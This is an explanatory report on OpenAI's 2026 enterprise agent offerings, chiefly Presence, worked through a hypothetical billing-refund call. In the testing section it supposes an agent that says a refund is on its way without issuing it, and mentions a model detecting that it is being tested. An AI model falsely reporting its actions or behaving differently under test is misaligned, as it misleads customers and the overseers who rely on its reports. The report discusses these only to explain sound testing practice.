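# Where OpenAI Presence fits among OpenAI's 2026 enterprise agent offerings

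## What OpenAI sold to companies in 2026, and the words needed to compare it

OpenAI Presence is a managed product for running AI agents that talk to a company's customers or staff by voice or chat. It went on sale on 22 July 2026 and was OpenAI's fourth launch that year for businesses that want agents. By then the offerings overlapped enough that the choice between them was not obvious.

A company that wants to hand a job to an agent, such as answering billing calls or preparing the month-end accounts, has several options. Its employees can build an agent inside ChatGPT. The company can also adopt a platform for running many agents at once, bring in engineers to build something for it, or ask OpenAI to set up a Presence agent. Or it can write the agent itself on top of OpenAI's models, as companies did before these offerings existed.

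### Four launches in under six months

On 5 February, OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier as a platform for building and managing many agents across a company, with shared data and a separate identity and set of permissions for each agent. Workspace agents followed on 22 April. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as shared agents that employees build and run themselves in ChatGPT or Slack. On 11 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned firm that places engineers inside client organisations. Presence followed in July. OpenAI (2026) described it as a way to put agents to work on one specific job at a time, with its staff helping to set up each agent.

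Frontier and workspace agents are software, while the Deployment Company is a services firm that mainly provides the work of engineers. Presence combines software and services, since the software comes only with people to install it. The distinction is a little blurry because OpenAI also offered to pair its engineers with Frontier customers. But an employee with the right ChatGPT plan and permissions can start building a workspace agent by clicking "Agents" in the sidebar, and nobody can start a Presence agent that way.

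The launches also differed in availability. OpenAI released Frontier to a limited set of customers in February and promised broader access over the following months. Workspace agents began as a research preview and became generally available on 22 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI kept adding to its offerings after July. Later entries in its release notes show that on 29 September ChatGPT Enterprise gained recurring tasks that a team maintains together and a version of ChatGPT that colleagues can address by name in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Both are closely related to workspace agents.

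### The terms, worked through one phone call

A customer rings a company about a $60 charge on a bill. The customer doesn't recognise it and wants the money back.

An agent here means an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools and company systems. A simple chatbot only answers questions, for example by reciting a refund policy. OpenAI used a similar case to explain Presence. The agent works out what the caller wants, verifies who is calling, looks up the account, applies the company's policy and takes an approved action, which for a refund request would be issuing the refund. OpenAI calls such systems AI coworkers on Frontier and workspace agents in ChatGPT, but both are agents by this definition.

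A guardrail is a check that blocks or interrupts an agent when it goes outside set limits. For example, if the agent is about to refund $600 instead of $60, a ceiling on refunds could stop it. Someone at the company has to choose that ceiling, and it wouldn't prevent a small refund to the wrong person.

Or suppose the caller says that a thief has been using the account. The company wants people to deal with fraud, so the agent passes the case to a member of staff, which is called an escalation or handoff. Ideally the agent also passes on the details so that the caller doesn't have to repeat them. OpenAI's help page on Presence lists "structured context for the receiving team" among the controls a deployment can include. An escalation isn't necessarily a failure, and in this case it is the right outcome and better than the agent "resolving" the call alone.

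Someone must connect the agent to the phone line and the billing system before any of this can happen. A forward deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation to build and launch a system there. Rijo (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineer*, traces the role to Palantir, the data software company. Fore (2026) reported in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* that large technology firms have since copied the role and pay nearly $200,000 for it. OpenAI's London job advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, covers finding out what the customer needs, scoping and designing the system, and taking it into live use, as well as building it.

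A systems integrator, an outside firm that connects new software to a company's existing systems, does some of the same work. If the disputed charge is in a twenty-year-old billing database, the integrator may well be the firm that already knows how that database works.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is used in two of the four offerings. It runs workspace agents and proposes changes to Presence agents after they go live. For example, if dozens of callers dispute the same badly labelled charge and the agent escalates every case, Codex could review those conversations and suggest a new instruction for handling the charge. Staff then test and approve the change before it is used with callers, a step that Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026) also highlights.

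The last term is limited general availability, which is how OpenAI sells Presence. Any customer on a suitable plan can normally get a software product that is generally available. When availability is limited, the vendor sells only to customers it accepts, and there is no open sign-up. According to OpenAI's help page, access to Presence depends on the job's fit, the customer's readiness, and available delivery capacity. A company with a suitable billing line could therefore still have to wait.

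### Building the agent oneself

The older option is OpenAI's API, which lets a company's own software send requests to OpenAI's models and get answers back. OpenAI kept the API open when it launched Presence, and promised in its July launch post that voice customers would continue to have API access to its most advanced models.

That route had improved a good deal weeks earlier. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three models for live speech. The main one, GPT-Realtime-2, holds a spoken conversation while it reasons and uses tools. On the billing call, it could say "let me check that" while it looks up the account, run several lookups at once, and recover when the caller corrects an account number halfway through. Its context window, the amount of conversation it can take into account, grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Tokens are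 the small units into which a model divides text or sound. GPT-Realtime-2 costs $32 per million tokens of audio input and $64 per million tokens of audio output. Of the other two models, one translates speech as people talk, at $0.034 a minute, and the other transcribes it, at $0.017 a minute.

By September, developers could also choose GPT-Live-1, a newer model that listens and speaks at the same time. It passes harder reasoning and tool use to a second model, which the developer can choose from OpenAI or another provider. The voice part costs $0.05 a minute, so a ten-minute billing call costs $0.50 before the second model's charges. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI said that Presence also uses GPT-Live-1 for its real-time voice conversations. A company that builds its own agent can therefore use the same voice model as a Presence customer,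 so anything Presence adds must be in the parts around the model.

Those parts are considerable. OpenAI's developer guide to phone calls shows how much of a call stays in the company's hands, and a working agent needs some things besides:

- The company needs a telephone connection. It gets a number and a line from a provider such as Twilio, which turns the call into internet traffic and routes it to OpenAI. OpenAI then notifies the company's server, and the server has to accept or reject the call and send the instructions that the model will follow.
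- It needs its own identity checks. A call arrives with information about where it came from, but OpenAI warns developers to treat this as "untrusted caller metadata, not authorization". Knowing the caller's number does not establish that the account holder is on the line.
- It needs policies, and code that enforces them. The model can ask for a refund, but the company's software has to decide whether the rules allow one and then issue it. It also has to make sure that this happens once. Notifications can arrive in duplicate, and OpenAI advises giving each action a single handler so that a tool doesn't run twice. In the billing example, a mistake here would mean two refunds.
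- It needs somewhere to send escalations. The API has a command that transfers a live call to another address. The company decides when to use it, and has to have someone there to pick up.
- It needs tests. Someone has to write trial conversations, decide what a correct ending looks like, and run them again whenever the policy or the model changes. The models do change: GPT-Realtime-2 had two successors by September.
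- It needs monitoring. The server can keep a second connection open during the call to receive transcripts and events, but the company still has to decide who reads them and what should raise an alarm.

OpenAI's automatic classifiers monitor live sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks the company's rules on harmful content, but they don't prevent an agent from issuing the wrong refund in a polite, harmless conversation. OpenAI also provides a separate toolkit that helps developers add guardrails. Its rules require developers to make it clear to callers that they are talking to AI, unless the context makes it obvious.

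One customer's figures give a rough idea of how much work this takes. Tony Stoyanov, a technology chief whose company runs voice conversations with patients, told OpenAI that moving to GPT-Live-1 from an older chain of separate speech and language models had simplified the code base by 80% and removed 23,000 lines. If both figures describe the same code, about 6,000 lines remained. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, and a clinic's booking line differs from a bank's, but the figures suggest that better models reduce the work of building a voice agent without eliminating it.

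### OpenAI's account of why companies stall

OpenAI justified selling more than models by arguing throughout the year that companies' main difficulty was building and running agents. In February it wrote that what slows companies down "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run", and it called the gap between what models can do and what teams manage to deploy the "opportunity gap". The April post on workspace agents quoted a customer, Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling, making a similar point: "The hard part of building an agent is not the model." The May announcement of the Deployment Company made a similar argument. In July OpenAI wrote that the challenge "is no longer proving that AI agents can work" and that the difficulty now was making them reliable enough for valuable work in live use.

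OpenAI described the problem somewhat differently in February and July, though. In February, the problem was mostly that agents were isolated. They could not see enough of the company's data, and each new agent risked adding to the confusion. By July, the problem was keeping agents dependable, especially as products, policies and customers' behaviour change. Each description supported the product OpenAI was offering that day, which was a platform for shared data in February and a managed process for testing and updating agents in July.

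OpenAI had commercial reasons to want customers to believe that the model is the easy part. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* set the Frontier launch against rivals' gains with business customers, and described Anthropic and Google as having the stronger reputation in that market. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* called Frontier by itself "yet another agent builder and control tower tool", but considered it critical for OpenAI because the company had to sell businesses something beyond language models.

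The diagnosis may still be right. Anthropic and Google were turning to deployment engineers too, as Liang (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, and companies don't usually hire expensive staff to solve a problem that doesn't exist. But all three companies have a stake in the diagnosis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. In the February post, OpenAI supported the diagnosis with its experience with more than a million businesses and a handful of success stories, most of them from unnamed firms. It didn't report how many agent projects had stalled, or how many had stalled for each reason.

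OpenAI's voice releases are also hard to reconcile with the idea that model ability had stopped mattering. The May and September posts promoted new models as better than earlier ones at handling interruptions, corrections and long calls. Alex Levy, Yelp's chief technology officer, credited one of the new models, GPT-Live-1, with "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" on the company's phone-answering service. For telephone work, at least, it seems likely that both model ability and integration were holding companies back in 2026. A company can tell which problem it has from how its own trial agent fails. If the agent can't access the billing records, it needs integration work. If it keeps mishearing the account number, it needs a different model, and paying for a team of on-site engineers may be an expensive way to find that out.

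## What a company could already do with workspace agents and Frontier

A workspace agent was probably the quickest way for a company to get a trial agent in 2026, while Frontier was a bigger commitment. Both existed before Presence, so a company considering Presence in July had to ask how much of the job one of them could already do.

### Building a workspace agent

Suppose a billing manager wants a report every Monday on the charges customers disputed the week before. The complaints arrive in a shared mailbox, and someone on the team spends Monday morning counting them.

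The manager opens Agents in the ChatGPT sidebar, selects Create and describes the job in ordinary language. ChatGPT drafts a plan, which the manager can edit before selecting "Build this agent", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* show that ChatGPT has also asked setup questions during this process since late May. The manager can instead start from a template. At launch, OpenAI offered templates for finance, sales and marketing, among others.

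The manager then uses the builder to give the agent its tools. Most of these are apps, which connect the agent to software such as Google Drive, SharePoint or Slack, and the manager can use only those the company's administrators have enabled. If the disputes are stored in an in-house system, the company can supply its own connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. The manager can also add skills, which are saved instructions for a particular process, such as how the finance team classifies a disputed charge. The manager can upload reference files as well, up to 512 MB each and 10 GB per agent, though OpenAI warns that a very large collection may stop the agent from running.

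The manager then previews the agent by typing a sample request, reading the output and changing the instructions until the result looks right. This tests only the requests the manager thought of, so an agent that handles a quiet week's complaints well may still handle the complaints after a price rise badly.

The manager selects Create to finish the agent, and can then keep it private, share it by link with anyone in the organisation, or publish it in the company's directory. To use it in Slack, the team adds OpenAI's app to a channel, gives the agent a handle, and chooses whether it replies to every message or only when someone mentions it. A Slack administrator may have to approve this first.

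A run can start in several ways. A colleague can type @ and the agent's name in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, or call the agent in Slack. The manager can schedule runs, which is all the Monday report needs. Other software can also start a run through an API trigger. For example, the billing software could send a message whenever a customer disputes more than $500, and the agent would start investigating the case. The agent runs in the cloud, so nobody has to leave a computer on.

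### Whose account the agent uses, and what it may do with it

An agent needs an account to read a mailbox. With what OpenAI calls an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, and the agent gets that person's access. With an agent-owned account, everyone shares one connection and nobody has to sign in during the run.

The shared connection is convenient but can expose private information. If the billing manager sets it up with a personal mailbox, colleagues who run the agent might be able to ask about the manager's other email, including messages about their own salaries. OpenAI instead recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual, with access only to what the job requires. In Slack the builder has to use a shared connection because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack can't pause a run while each person signs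 in. Memory is easier to contain because the agent keeps separate memories for each ChatGPT user and each Slack channel, and carries nothing over between ChatGPT and Slack.

The next control covers write actions, which change something, such as sending a message or editing a spreadsheet. By default, the agent asks a person before each one. The builder can switch this to "Never ask" for some apps or set different rules for particular actions. The default is sensible, but it can delay unattended work. If the Monday report is ready at six in the morning and posting it requires approval, it will presumably wait until someone arrives to approve it. Builders therefore have a reason to turn off approval, but they need some other limit when they do.

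Action constraints can provide part of that limit. The builder describes a restriction in plain language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it. A rule might let the agent email only addresses at the company's own domain, or read only one Google Doc. Administrators can also set limits like these for the whole workspace.

A constraint limits what an agent can ask an app to do, but doesn't filter what the app sends back. OpenAI gives the example of a rule against searching email for the word "confidential". A permitted search could still return a message containing that word. So a company worried about leaks should probably rely on limits to where an agent can send things or which documents it can open, rather than on banned search terms.

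Administrators also control access by role, with separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them in the directory, and publishing agents that use shared connections. At launch, OpenAI turned workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers and on by default for Business customers, so a firm on the Business plan could have had agents running before anyone there had considered rules for them.

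Several people can have editing rights to the same agent, and any of them can change its instructions and publish a new version. If the new version is worse, the team can restore an earlier one from the version history. OpenAI's instructions for editors don't include approval by a second person, so a company that wants that step, which staff perform for changes to a Presence agent, has to add it. OpenAI advised administrators to set their own expectations for review, approval and rollback before widely releasing any agent that can write to other systems.

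The Compliance API, a feed for auditors and security teams, gives Enterprise and Edu customers the fullest records. It includes the configuration of every agent, a log of every change and a trace of every run. OpenAI said 99% of logged events appear in under 30 minutes. A security team can use these records to work out what an agent did and then suspend it, but often too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

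The agent's own analytics page contains much less. It counts runs and unique users, so a Monday report that has been wrong for a month will still appear as four successful runs.

### What the agents did, and what they cost

Rippling is one of the few named customers for which OpenAI reported time saved by a workspace agent. A sales consultant there built one without an engineering team. It researches accounts, summarises recorded sales calls and posts a brief on each deal in the team's Slack room. Rippling's Ankur Bhatt told OpenAI that this work "used to take reps 5-6 hours a week" and now runs in the background.

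Bhatt seems to mean that each sales representative spent that long, in which case the agent took over roughly an eighth of a 40-hour week. The figure could also cover the whole team, which would make the saving small. Bhatt gave no figures for how often the briefs contain mistakes or how long representatives now spend checking them.

OpenAI's accounting team built an agent for the month-end close, the work of finalising a month's accounts. It prepares journal entries, reconciles balance sheets and analyses variances, and OpenAI says it finishes in minutes. It also produces workpapers with the underlying inputs and control totals, which are useful because an accountant can check the totals without redoing all the work.

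Employees see the output first in nearly all of OpenAI's launch examples. One agent reviews requests for software and files IT tickets. Another gathers product feedback into a weekly summary, and a third answers employees' questions in Slack. OpenAI's sales agent drafts follow-up emails in a representative's inbox, so the representative can catch a bad one before a customer reads it.

When workspace agents left their research preview in May, OpenAI gave administrators a view of agents' activity and usage. OpenAI had planned to start charging on 6 May but extended the free period. Credit pricing began on 6 July, the date it had announced in its May release notes.

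The price of a run depends on how much text the agent reads and writes. In late November, OpenAI charged 100 credits per million tokens of input, 10 credits per million tokens of cached input (text that the model has recently processed and can reuse), and 500 credits per million tokens of output. Suppose the Monday report takes 60,000 tokens of new input, 200,000 of cached input and 10,000 of output:

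(0.06 × 100) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.01 × 500) = 6 + 2 + 5 = 13 credits

That is within the range of 5 to 25 credits that OpenAI gives for a typical run. In September, OpenAI charged enterprise customers $0.05 a minute for ChatGPT voice if they paid in dollars and 1.25 credits a minute if they paid in credits, which makes a credit worth about four cents. If the same rate holds for agents, a typical run costs roughly 20 cents to a dollar, though contracts may well differ.

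At that price the Monday report costs about $50 a year at most. But an agent that replies to every message in a busy Slack channel would cost $40 to $200 a day, assuming 200 messages a day and a typical run for each. Agents draw credits from the same company pool as Codex and several other ChatGPT features. In April OpenAI offered spending limits for the workspace and for roles, but not for individual agents. By June administrators could also set monthly limits for groups and users.

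Some signs suggest that OpenAI's attention has moved away from workspace agents. The November rate card lists GPT-5.6 as the only model for them, while Codex users can choose from the newer GPT-6.2 models. In April OpenAI called workspace agents "an evolution of GPTs", the customised versions of ChatGPT that many teams had already made, and promised an easy way to convert GPTs into workspace agents. But according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, creators are now supposed to move their GPTs to plugins, which bundle instructions, files and connected apps, and most affected Enterprise workspaces will lose their old GPTs on 11 December 2026. This doesn't mean that OpenAI will drop workspace agents, but a company that wants to depend on one for years should ask OpenAI about its plans.

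### Why a workspace agent can't run a helpline

The billing manager couldn't use a workspace agent to answer customers directly, because OpenAI designed the sharing options for colleagues. The widest option reaches everyone in the organisation, and an owner can send individual invitations only to active members of the workspace. Using the agent in Slack doesn't help much, because OpenAI advises builders who connect a personal account there to keep the agent in a trusted channel with only company employees.

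A company's website could use the API trigger to pass a customer's question to the agent, but the API doesn't send back an answer for the website to show. In June, an earlier version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* warned that the API accepted the request and returned nothing else, not even a number for tracking the run. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026), a guide from the same month, tells developers to look for the result in "the agent's destination", meaning whatever app the agent writes to.

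OpenAI has since improved the trigger slightly. The company's software can now receive a link to the ChatGPT conversation and, in a beta version, a run number it can use to check whether the run is waiting, under way, suspended, complete or failed. But OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* says that "the agent's response cannot currently be retrieved through the API". By late November OpenAI had removed a similar sentence from its help page. The page still described only the link and the run number, with no way to fetch an answer, so the limit very likely still applied.

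This makes the trigger unsuitable for a live conversation. A customer on the phone can't wait for a queued request, and a link to a ChatGPT conversation is presumably useless to someone without an account in the company's workspace. The speech feature the agents gained in May only lets them include an audio file in a response.

The trigger can still be useful behind a helpline. OpenAI's sample request is for an agent to summarise a customer's escalated complaint and recommend a response. A company's software can label each request with the email thread it belongs to, so the agent treats a customer's third message as part of the same dispute. It can also mark a repeated request as a retry to keep the agent from handling the same email twice. The agent could then leave a draft reply for staff to check and send.

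A company could go further and turn off approval for sending the reply, which would leave the agent writing to the public unattended. The preview and run logs could help staff judge the replies, but someone would have to read the logs and decide what counts as a good answer.

### How Frontier is put together

OpenAI designed Frontier, by contrast, for companies with agents in many departments and no common way to run them. Axios quoted Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, saying that most companies still lacked "a simple way to unleash the power of agents as teammates". The February launch post describes a platform where agents run on top of three shared layers.

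The lowest layer is shared business context. Frontier connects a company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications so that agents can draw on the same information. OpenAI calls this a "semantic layer", a term that usually means a set of agreed definitions between raw data and the people or programs that use it. For instance, the billing database may store charges under codes and identify a customer by a different number than the customer-records system does. Without shared definitions, someone has to explain these details to every new agent.

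In the agent execution layer, AI coworkers can handle files, run code and use tools. They also keep memories of past work, which are supposed to help with later tasks. They can run on the company's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers, a choice that could matter to a bank or a hospital that doesn't want some of its data to leave its own systems.

OpenAI gave the least detail on the third layer, evaluation and optimisation. Built-in tools are meant to show managers and AI coworkers what is working, so that the coworkers improve. The launch post doesn't explain how the tools score work or give an example of a coworker whose scores went up. It is hard to tell how much of the evaluation comes ready-made and how much customers have to define themselves.

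Employees can reach the agents through ChatGPT or the business applications they already use. OpenAI originally also offered access through its Atlas web browser, but in July it announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August and that its features would move into ChatGPT and Codex.

Each AI coworker on Frontier has its own identity, whereas workspace agents work through a user's account or a shared one. Suppose an agent signed in with the billing manager's account issues a refund it shouldn't have. The refund may appear in the records under the manager's name. With a separate identity, the company should be able to see which AI coworker issued the refund and withdraw its permissions without locking anybody out. A builder can get some of the same benefit by giving a workspace agent a service account, but this is optional.

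A company can also use Frontier with agents that it built itself or bought from other vendors. OpenAI promised that the company would not have to abandon those agents or move its data into new formats. The post attributes this to "open standards" without naming any. A buyer would have to find out whether a particular vendor's agent will connect, and whether Frontier can restrict that agent or only supply it with data.

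The other vendors may also have doubts. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, had dreamed of a single platform for creating and managing all of an organisation's AI tools. OpenAI presented Frontier as a way to power applications such as Salesforce and Workday, but Goldman asked in the headline whether it could eventually replace them. If the makers of those applications think it could, they have a reason to make connecting to Frontier difficult.

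### Who had Frontier, and one case with numbers

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first adopters. It also said that dozens of existing customers, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had "piloted Frontier's approach", which may mean that they tried the methods before there was a finished product.

The launch post has no results for any of these companies. It includes a testimonial from Joe Park, State Farm's chief digital information officer, about giving better tools to "thousands of State Farm agents and employees", where "agents" means people who sell insurance.

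The most detailed case comes from a customer that OpenAI didn't name. Millions of the company's hardware tests had failed, and its engineers spent nearly half their time searching simulation logs, internal documents and code for the causes. With Frontier, AI coworkers gather this material, investigate the failure, and report the most likely cause and what to do next. OpenAI says this cut the time to identify a cause from about four hours per failure to a few minutes, and saved thousands of engineering hours a year.

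The figures are less impressive in scale than they first look. An engineer works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so if the search took nearly half of everyone's time and added up to thousands of hours, the team probably had ten engineers or fewer. At four hours per failure, fewer than 10,000 hours would cover at most 2,500 failures a year, so the engineers can have investigated only a tiny share of the millions of failures by hand. The benefit could be larger than OpenAI's figure, since AI coworkers might get to failures that nobody had time for. Or most of the failures could have been repeats that never needed four hours each.

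OpenAI also didn't report how often the "most likely" cause was correct. An engineer who has to confirm each suggestion spends more than a few minutes on it, though probably much less than four hours.

Even so, the case seems a good match for what Frontier offers. The evidence was scattered over several systems, and collecting it was most of the work. Mistakes also did fairly little harm, because an engineer who follows a wrong lead loses an afternoon and the customer never hears about it. The case is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI coworker would handle refunds, where the customer is the first to notice an error.

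OpenAI expected other companies to supply some of the agents. It started with six Frontier Partners, software firms that would learn what customers needed, design agents for them and support the deployment. Abridge and Ambience make tools for clinical notes, Harvey works in law, Clay handles sales data, and Decagon and Sierra sell customer-service agents. In February, a company on Frontier that wanted an agent for its billing line could have turned to Decagon or Sierra, both of which Presence would compete with five months later.

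### Whether a company can get Frontier now

It is unclear how far OpenAI has expanded access to Frontier since the limited release in February. In the launch post, OpenAI gave no prices and asked interested companies to contact their OpenAI team. That is still the practical step, and a company that was turned away in the spring has good reason to ask again.

OpenAI appears to have kept the Frontier name. In early December, its product page *Scale your team with workspace agents* still linked to "OpenAI Frontier" and described it as a single platform for managing AI across an organisation. This isn't strong evidence, since OpenAI evidently doesn't update the page very often. The same page still called workspace agents a research preview more than six months after that had stopped being true.

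### What each left to the customer

Suppose the billing manager's company wants an agent to take calls about disputed charges. Workspace agents have no channel to the public. Adding one would take most of the work needed to build the whole agent on OpenAI's API, and the API, unlike a workspace agent, returns an answer to the software that sends the request. The workspace agent would be more useful to the company's own staff, for the Monday report or for drafting replies to written complaints.

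Frontier could bring the billing agent much closer to working by giving it access to the customer's records, a place to run, and permission to issue refunds under its own identity. But somebody would still have to build the agent itself, including its refund limit and phone connection, even if OpenAI's engineers helped.

How much that matters depends on how many agents the company plans to run. If it plans fifty, it connects its data once and all fifty benefit from that work. But a company that only wants its billing calls answered would have to adopt a platform for managing many agents, and would still need to build the one it wants.

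## How a Presence agent is set up, tested and changed

Presence customers buy the agent itself, whereas with Frontier somebody still had to build it. OpenAI and the customer start each deployment with one job, such as resolving billing issues, and the agent gets only the information and system access that job requires. The customer then decides what the agent can do alone, what needs approval and when a person takes over.

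OpenAI's product page lists six kinds of job for a Presence agent. It can handle customer support, guide people through a claim, or talk to sales prospects and record which ones look promising. It can also answer employees' questions about leave and payroll, run an IT help desk, or take purchase orders from request to approval. All six involve recurring requests that the company usually has rules for. The risks range from the nuisance of a wrong answer about annual leave to a password reset for the wrong person, which could let an attacker into the company's systems.

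### One disputed charge, step by step

In this example, a caller wants $60 back for a charge on a bill. OpenAI has published the main steps of such a call but not the full instructions for any agent, so the rules here are hypothetical. The business in the example sells monthly plans and refunds a charge in full if the customer asks within 14 days. Its agent can refund up to $100 without approval and refers suspected fraud to a person.

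The agent first has to understand the request. "I don't recognise this charge" might mean that the caller forgot about a renewal, that the company charged them twice, or that somebody else has been using the account. The agent follows a standard operating procedure (SOP), a set of written instructions for one kind of case, and a good SOP would include questions to distinguish these possibilities. On the phone, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 can keep talking while a second model works on the case, so the caller shouldn't face a long silence during a lookup.

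Next, the agent verifies the caller. OpenAI and the client company choose the method for each deployment. The company might send a code to the phone number on the account and have its own software check the digits the caller reads back. This is safer than letting the model judge whether the caller sounds convincing. If the code is wrong, the agent shouldn't be able to access the account.

The agent then looks up the account through tools with scoped permissions, meaning each tool allows only certain operations on certain data. The agent might need to read the charges on the verified account, but not the full card number or anybody else's bill. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) gives a similar example from retail: a shop that limits which product databases an agent can use to answer sales questions.

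The lookup shows that the $60 charge was a monthly renewal nine days ago. That is within the company's 14-day limit, so the caller qualifies for a refund. The SOP might also require the agent to check that nobody has already refunded the charge, and to ask whether the caller wants to cancel the plan, which will otherwise renew next month.

Issuing the refund is an approved action, meaning one the company allows the agent to perform. A guardrail checks that the $60 refund is within the $100 ceiling. For larger amounts, the company could add an approval step in which the agent prepares the refund and a staff member confirms it. The agent's action history records the refund, so staff can later check what the agent did as well as what it told the caller.

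OpenAI's own phone line is probably the closest real counterpart to this example. TechRadar's *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build and get better* (2026) reported that the line takes actions on billing and refunds. Before Presence, OpenAI had an internal support system that began by answering questions and soon also handled refunds, invoices and service incident lookups (OpenAI, 2025).

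If the caller says that someone else has been using the account, the fraud escalation rule applies and the agent passes the call to a person. The context it sends could include how it verified the caller, which charge is in dispute, and what it has already done about the charge. If the agent refunded the $60 before the caller reported the fraud, an employee who can't see the refund might issue it again.

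### What the software enforces and what the company has to write

Some of these limits should hold however persuasive the caller is. If the agent has no tool for closing accounts, nobody can talk it into closing one. A maximum amount built into the refund tool holds even if the model misreads the policy.

Other rules depend on how the model interprets them. If the company wants the agent to be "flexible with long-standing customers", for example, the model has to decide who counts as long-standing and how flexible to be, so two similar calls could end differently. The company can reduce the problem by writing a more exact rule, such as one extra week for anyone who has been a customer for three years. It could then put the rule into the refund tool, where the software can check it.

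It isn't clear whether Presence guardrails are fixed code, models that read the conversation and can make mistakes, or a mix of the two. OpenAI wrote only that guardrails "can intervene when an interaction moves outside the company's boundaries." According to SiliconANGLE, they also regulate how an agent uses the systems it can access. A buyer should ask which kind of guardrail enforces each limit that protects money or private data.

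The software will enforce a limit even if somebody entered it wrongly, such as $1,000 instead of $100. A correctly entered rule can also be unclear. For example, a caller might ask on the fifteenth day about a charge that took two days to appear on the statement, and the 14-day rule doesn't settle whether it qualifies. Experienced staff may have answered that question years ago without writing the answer down, but the agent has only the information the company gives it.

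This is one reason a company can't just hand over its policy documents. OpenAI warns that an agent doesn't become ready for live use "simply by ingesting documents", and that each deployment also needs scoping, integration, testing, review and approval. OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*, a customer story about a different support product, makes the related point that a support agent must be able to carry out a solution, and needs the right tools and instructions to do so. An agent given only the refund policy might state the 14-day rule correctly but be unable to issue a refund.

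Someone at the company also has to keep the rules up to date. EMARKETER's *OpenAI Presence targets stickier revenues as AI firms release lower-cost models* advises customers to make one internal person responsible for policy guardrails. That seems right, because a refund rule may involve finance, legal and customer service, and each could assume that another department has updated the agent. Presence lets a company use the same policies, tests and escalation rules across voice and chat while varying other things by channel. Sharing the refund rule would at least prevent a caller and a chat user from getting different answers because only one agent was updated.

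### Testing the agent before customers reach it

Before launch, the team can test the agent in simulated conversations, which OpenAI divides into common requests, edge cases and higher-risk scenarios. For the billing agent, a common request would be a refund for last week's renewal. An edge case might be a customer who was charged twice and has already received a refund for one of the charges. In a higher-risk scenario, the caller can't supply the code, claims to have lost the phone, and gets angry when the agent won't open the account.

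Graders then check each conversation for four things:

- Outcome: did the right customer get the right amount back?
- Policy: did the agent verify the caller and apply the 14-day rule before it paid?
- Tool use: did it look up the correct account and issue the refund once?
- Escalation: did it pass on a case that needed a person, and keep one that didn't?

The checks are separate because an agent can pass one and fail another. Suppose the agent skips verification and refunds $60 to a customer who was entitled to it. A grader that checked only the outcome would pass the conversation, but the policy check should fail it because skipping verification could let a thief get a refund. Or the agent might say that the refund is on its way without ever using the refund tool. The transcript would look fine, and only the record of tool use would show that no refund was issued.

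OpenAI hasn't explained how Presence graders reach their scores. In its earlier support system, OpenAI used models as classifiers for tone, correctness and policy adherence, and Presence may well use something similar. Such graders can misjudge a conversation, so staff should read a sample of transcripts to check the scores.

A grader also needs a standard to grade against. The first step in OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a guide for developers who test their own systems, is to specify how the system should behave. The same must be broadly true of Presence. If nobody has written down that the agent should ask about cancelling the plan, a grader has no basis for marking the agent down when it doesn't ask.

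Good test conversations are also hard to write, because their writers tend to think of problems they have already solved. According to SiliconANGLE, Presence can create edge cases itself, which should help. Tests can also come from real calls. At OpenAI, support staff flagged strong and weak conversations from their daily work, and these became tests.

OpenAI also uses real conversations to test its own models before release. In a method called Deployment Simulation, it replays past conversations using the new model and studies the responses. The company found that this improved its estimates of how often a model would misbehave and reduced the risk that the model could detect the test. OpenAI hasn't said that Presence includes this method.

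A company could build a simple simulation from recordings of old billing calls, but the recorded customer was responding to what a human employee said at the time. Once the agent asks a different question, the rest of the recording no longer fits, and a person or a program has to play the caller. Testing refunds also requires a copy of the billing system that behaves like the real one. Otherwise, each successful simulation would issue a real $60 refund.

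### Changing the agent after launch

CXM's *OpenAI's Landmark New AI Agent Platform, Presence, Bets On Guardrails and Compliance* argues that agents fail gradually, as the company changes its policies and the agent no longer matches them, and rarely on the first day. An agent that passes every test in July may still be giving wrong answers by October. CXM therefore found the process for updating agents more interesting than the launch. It offers no data on how agents fail, but the argument is plausible because a team usually watches a new agent closely and then moves on to other work.

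The process starts with sessions, escalations and quality signals from live use, which indicate where the agent is performing poorly. Codex investigates them through a Presence plugin and suggests a change. Staff test the change against the version customers are using and, if they approve it, release it in a controlled way. OpenAI also lists rollback to an earlier version among the controls a deployment can include.

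OpenAI says this loop cut handoffs on its own phone line by 15 percentage points in ten days, with help from its launch team.

The example below, a change in refund policy, shows how the steps fit together. It is also hypothetical, although OpenAI's launch post included a screenshot of simulation results for a new annual refund policy.

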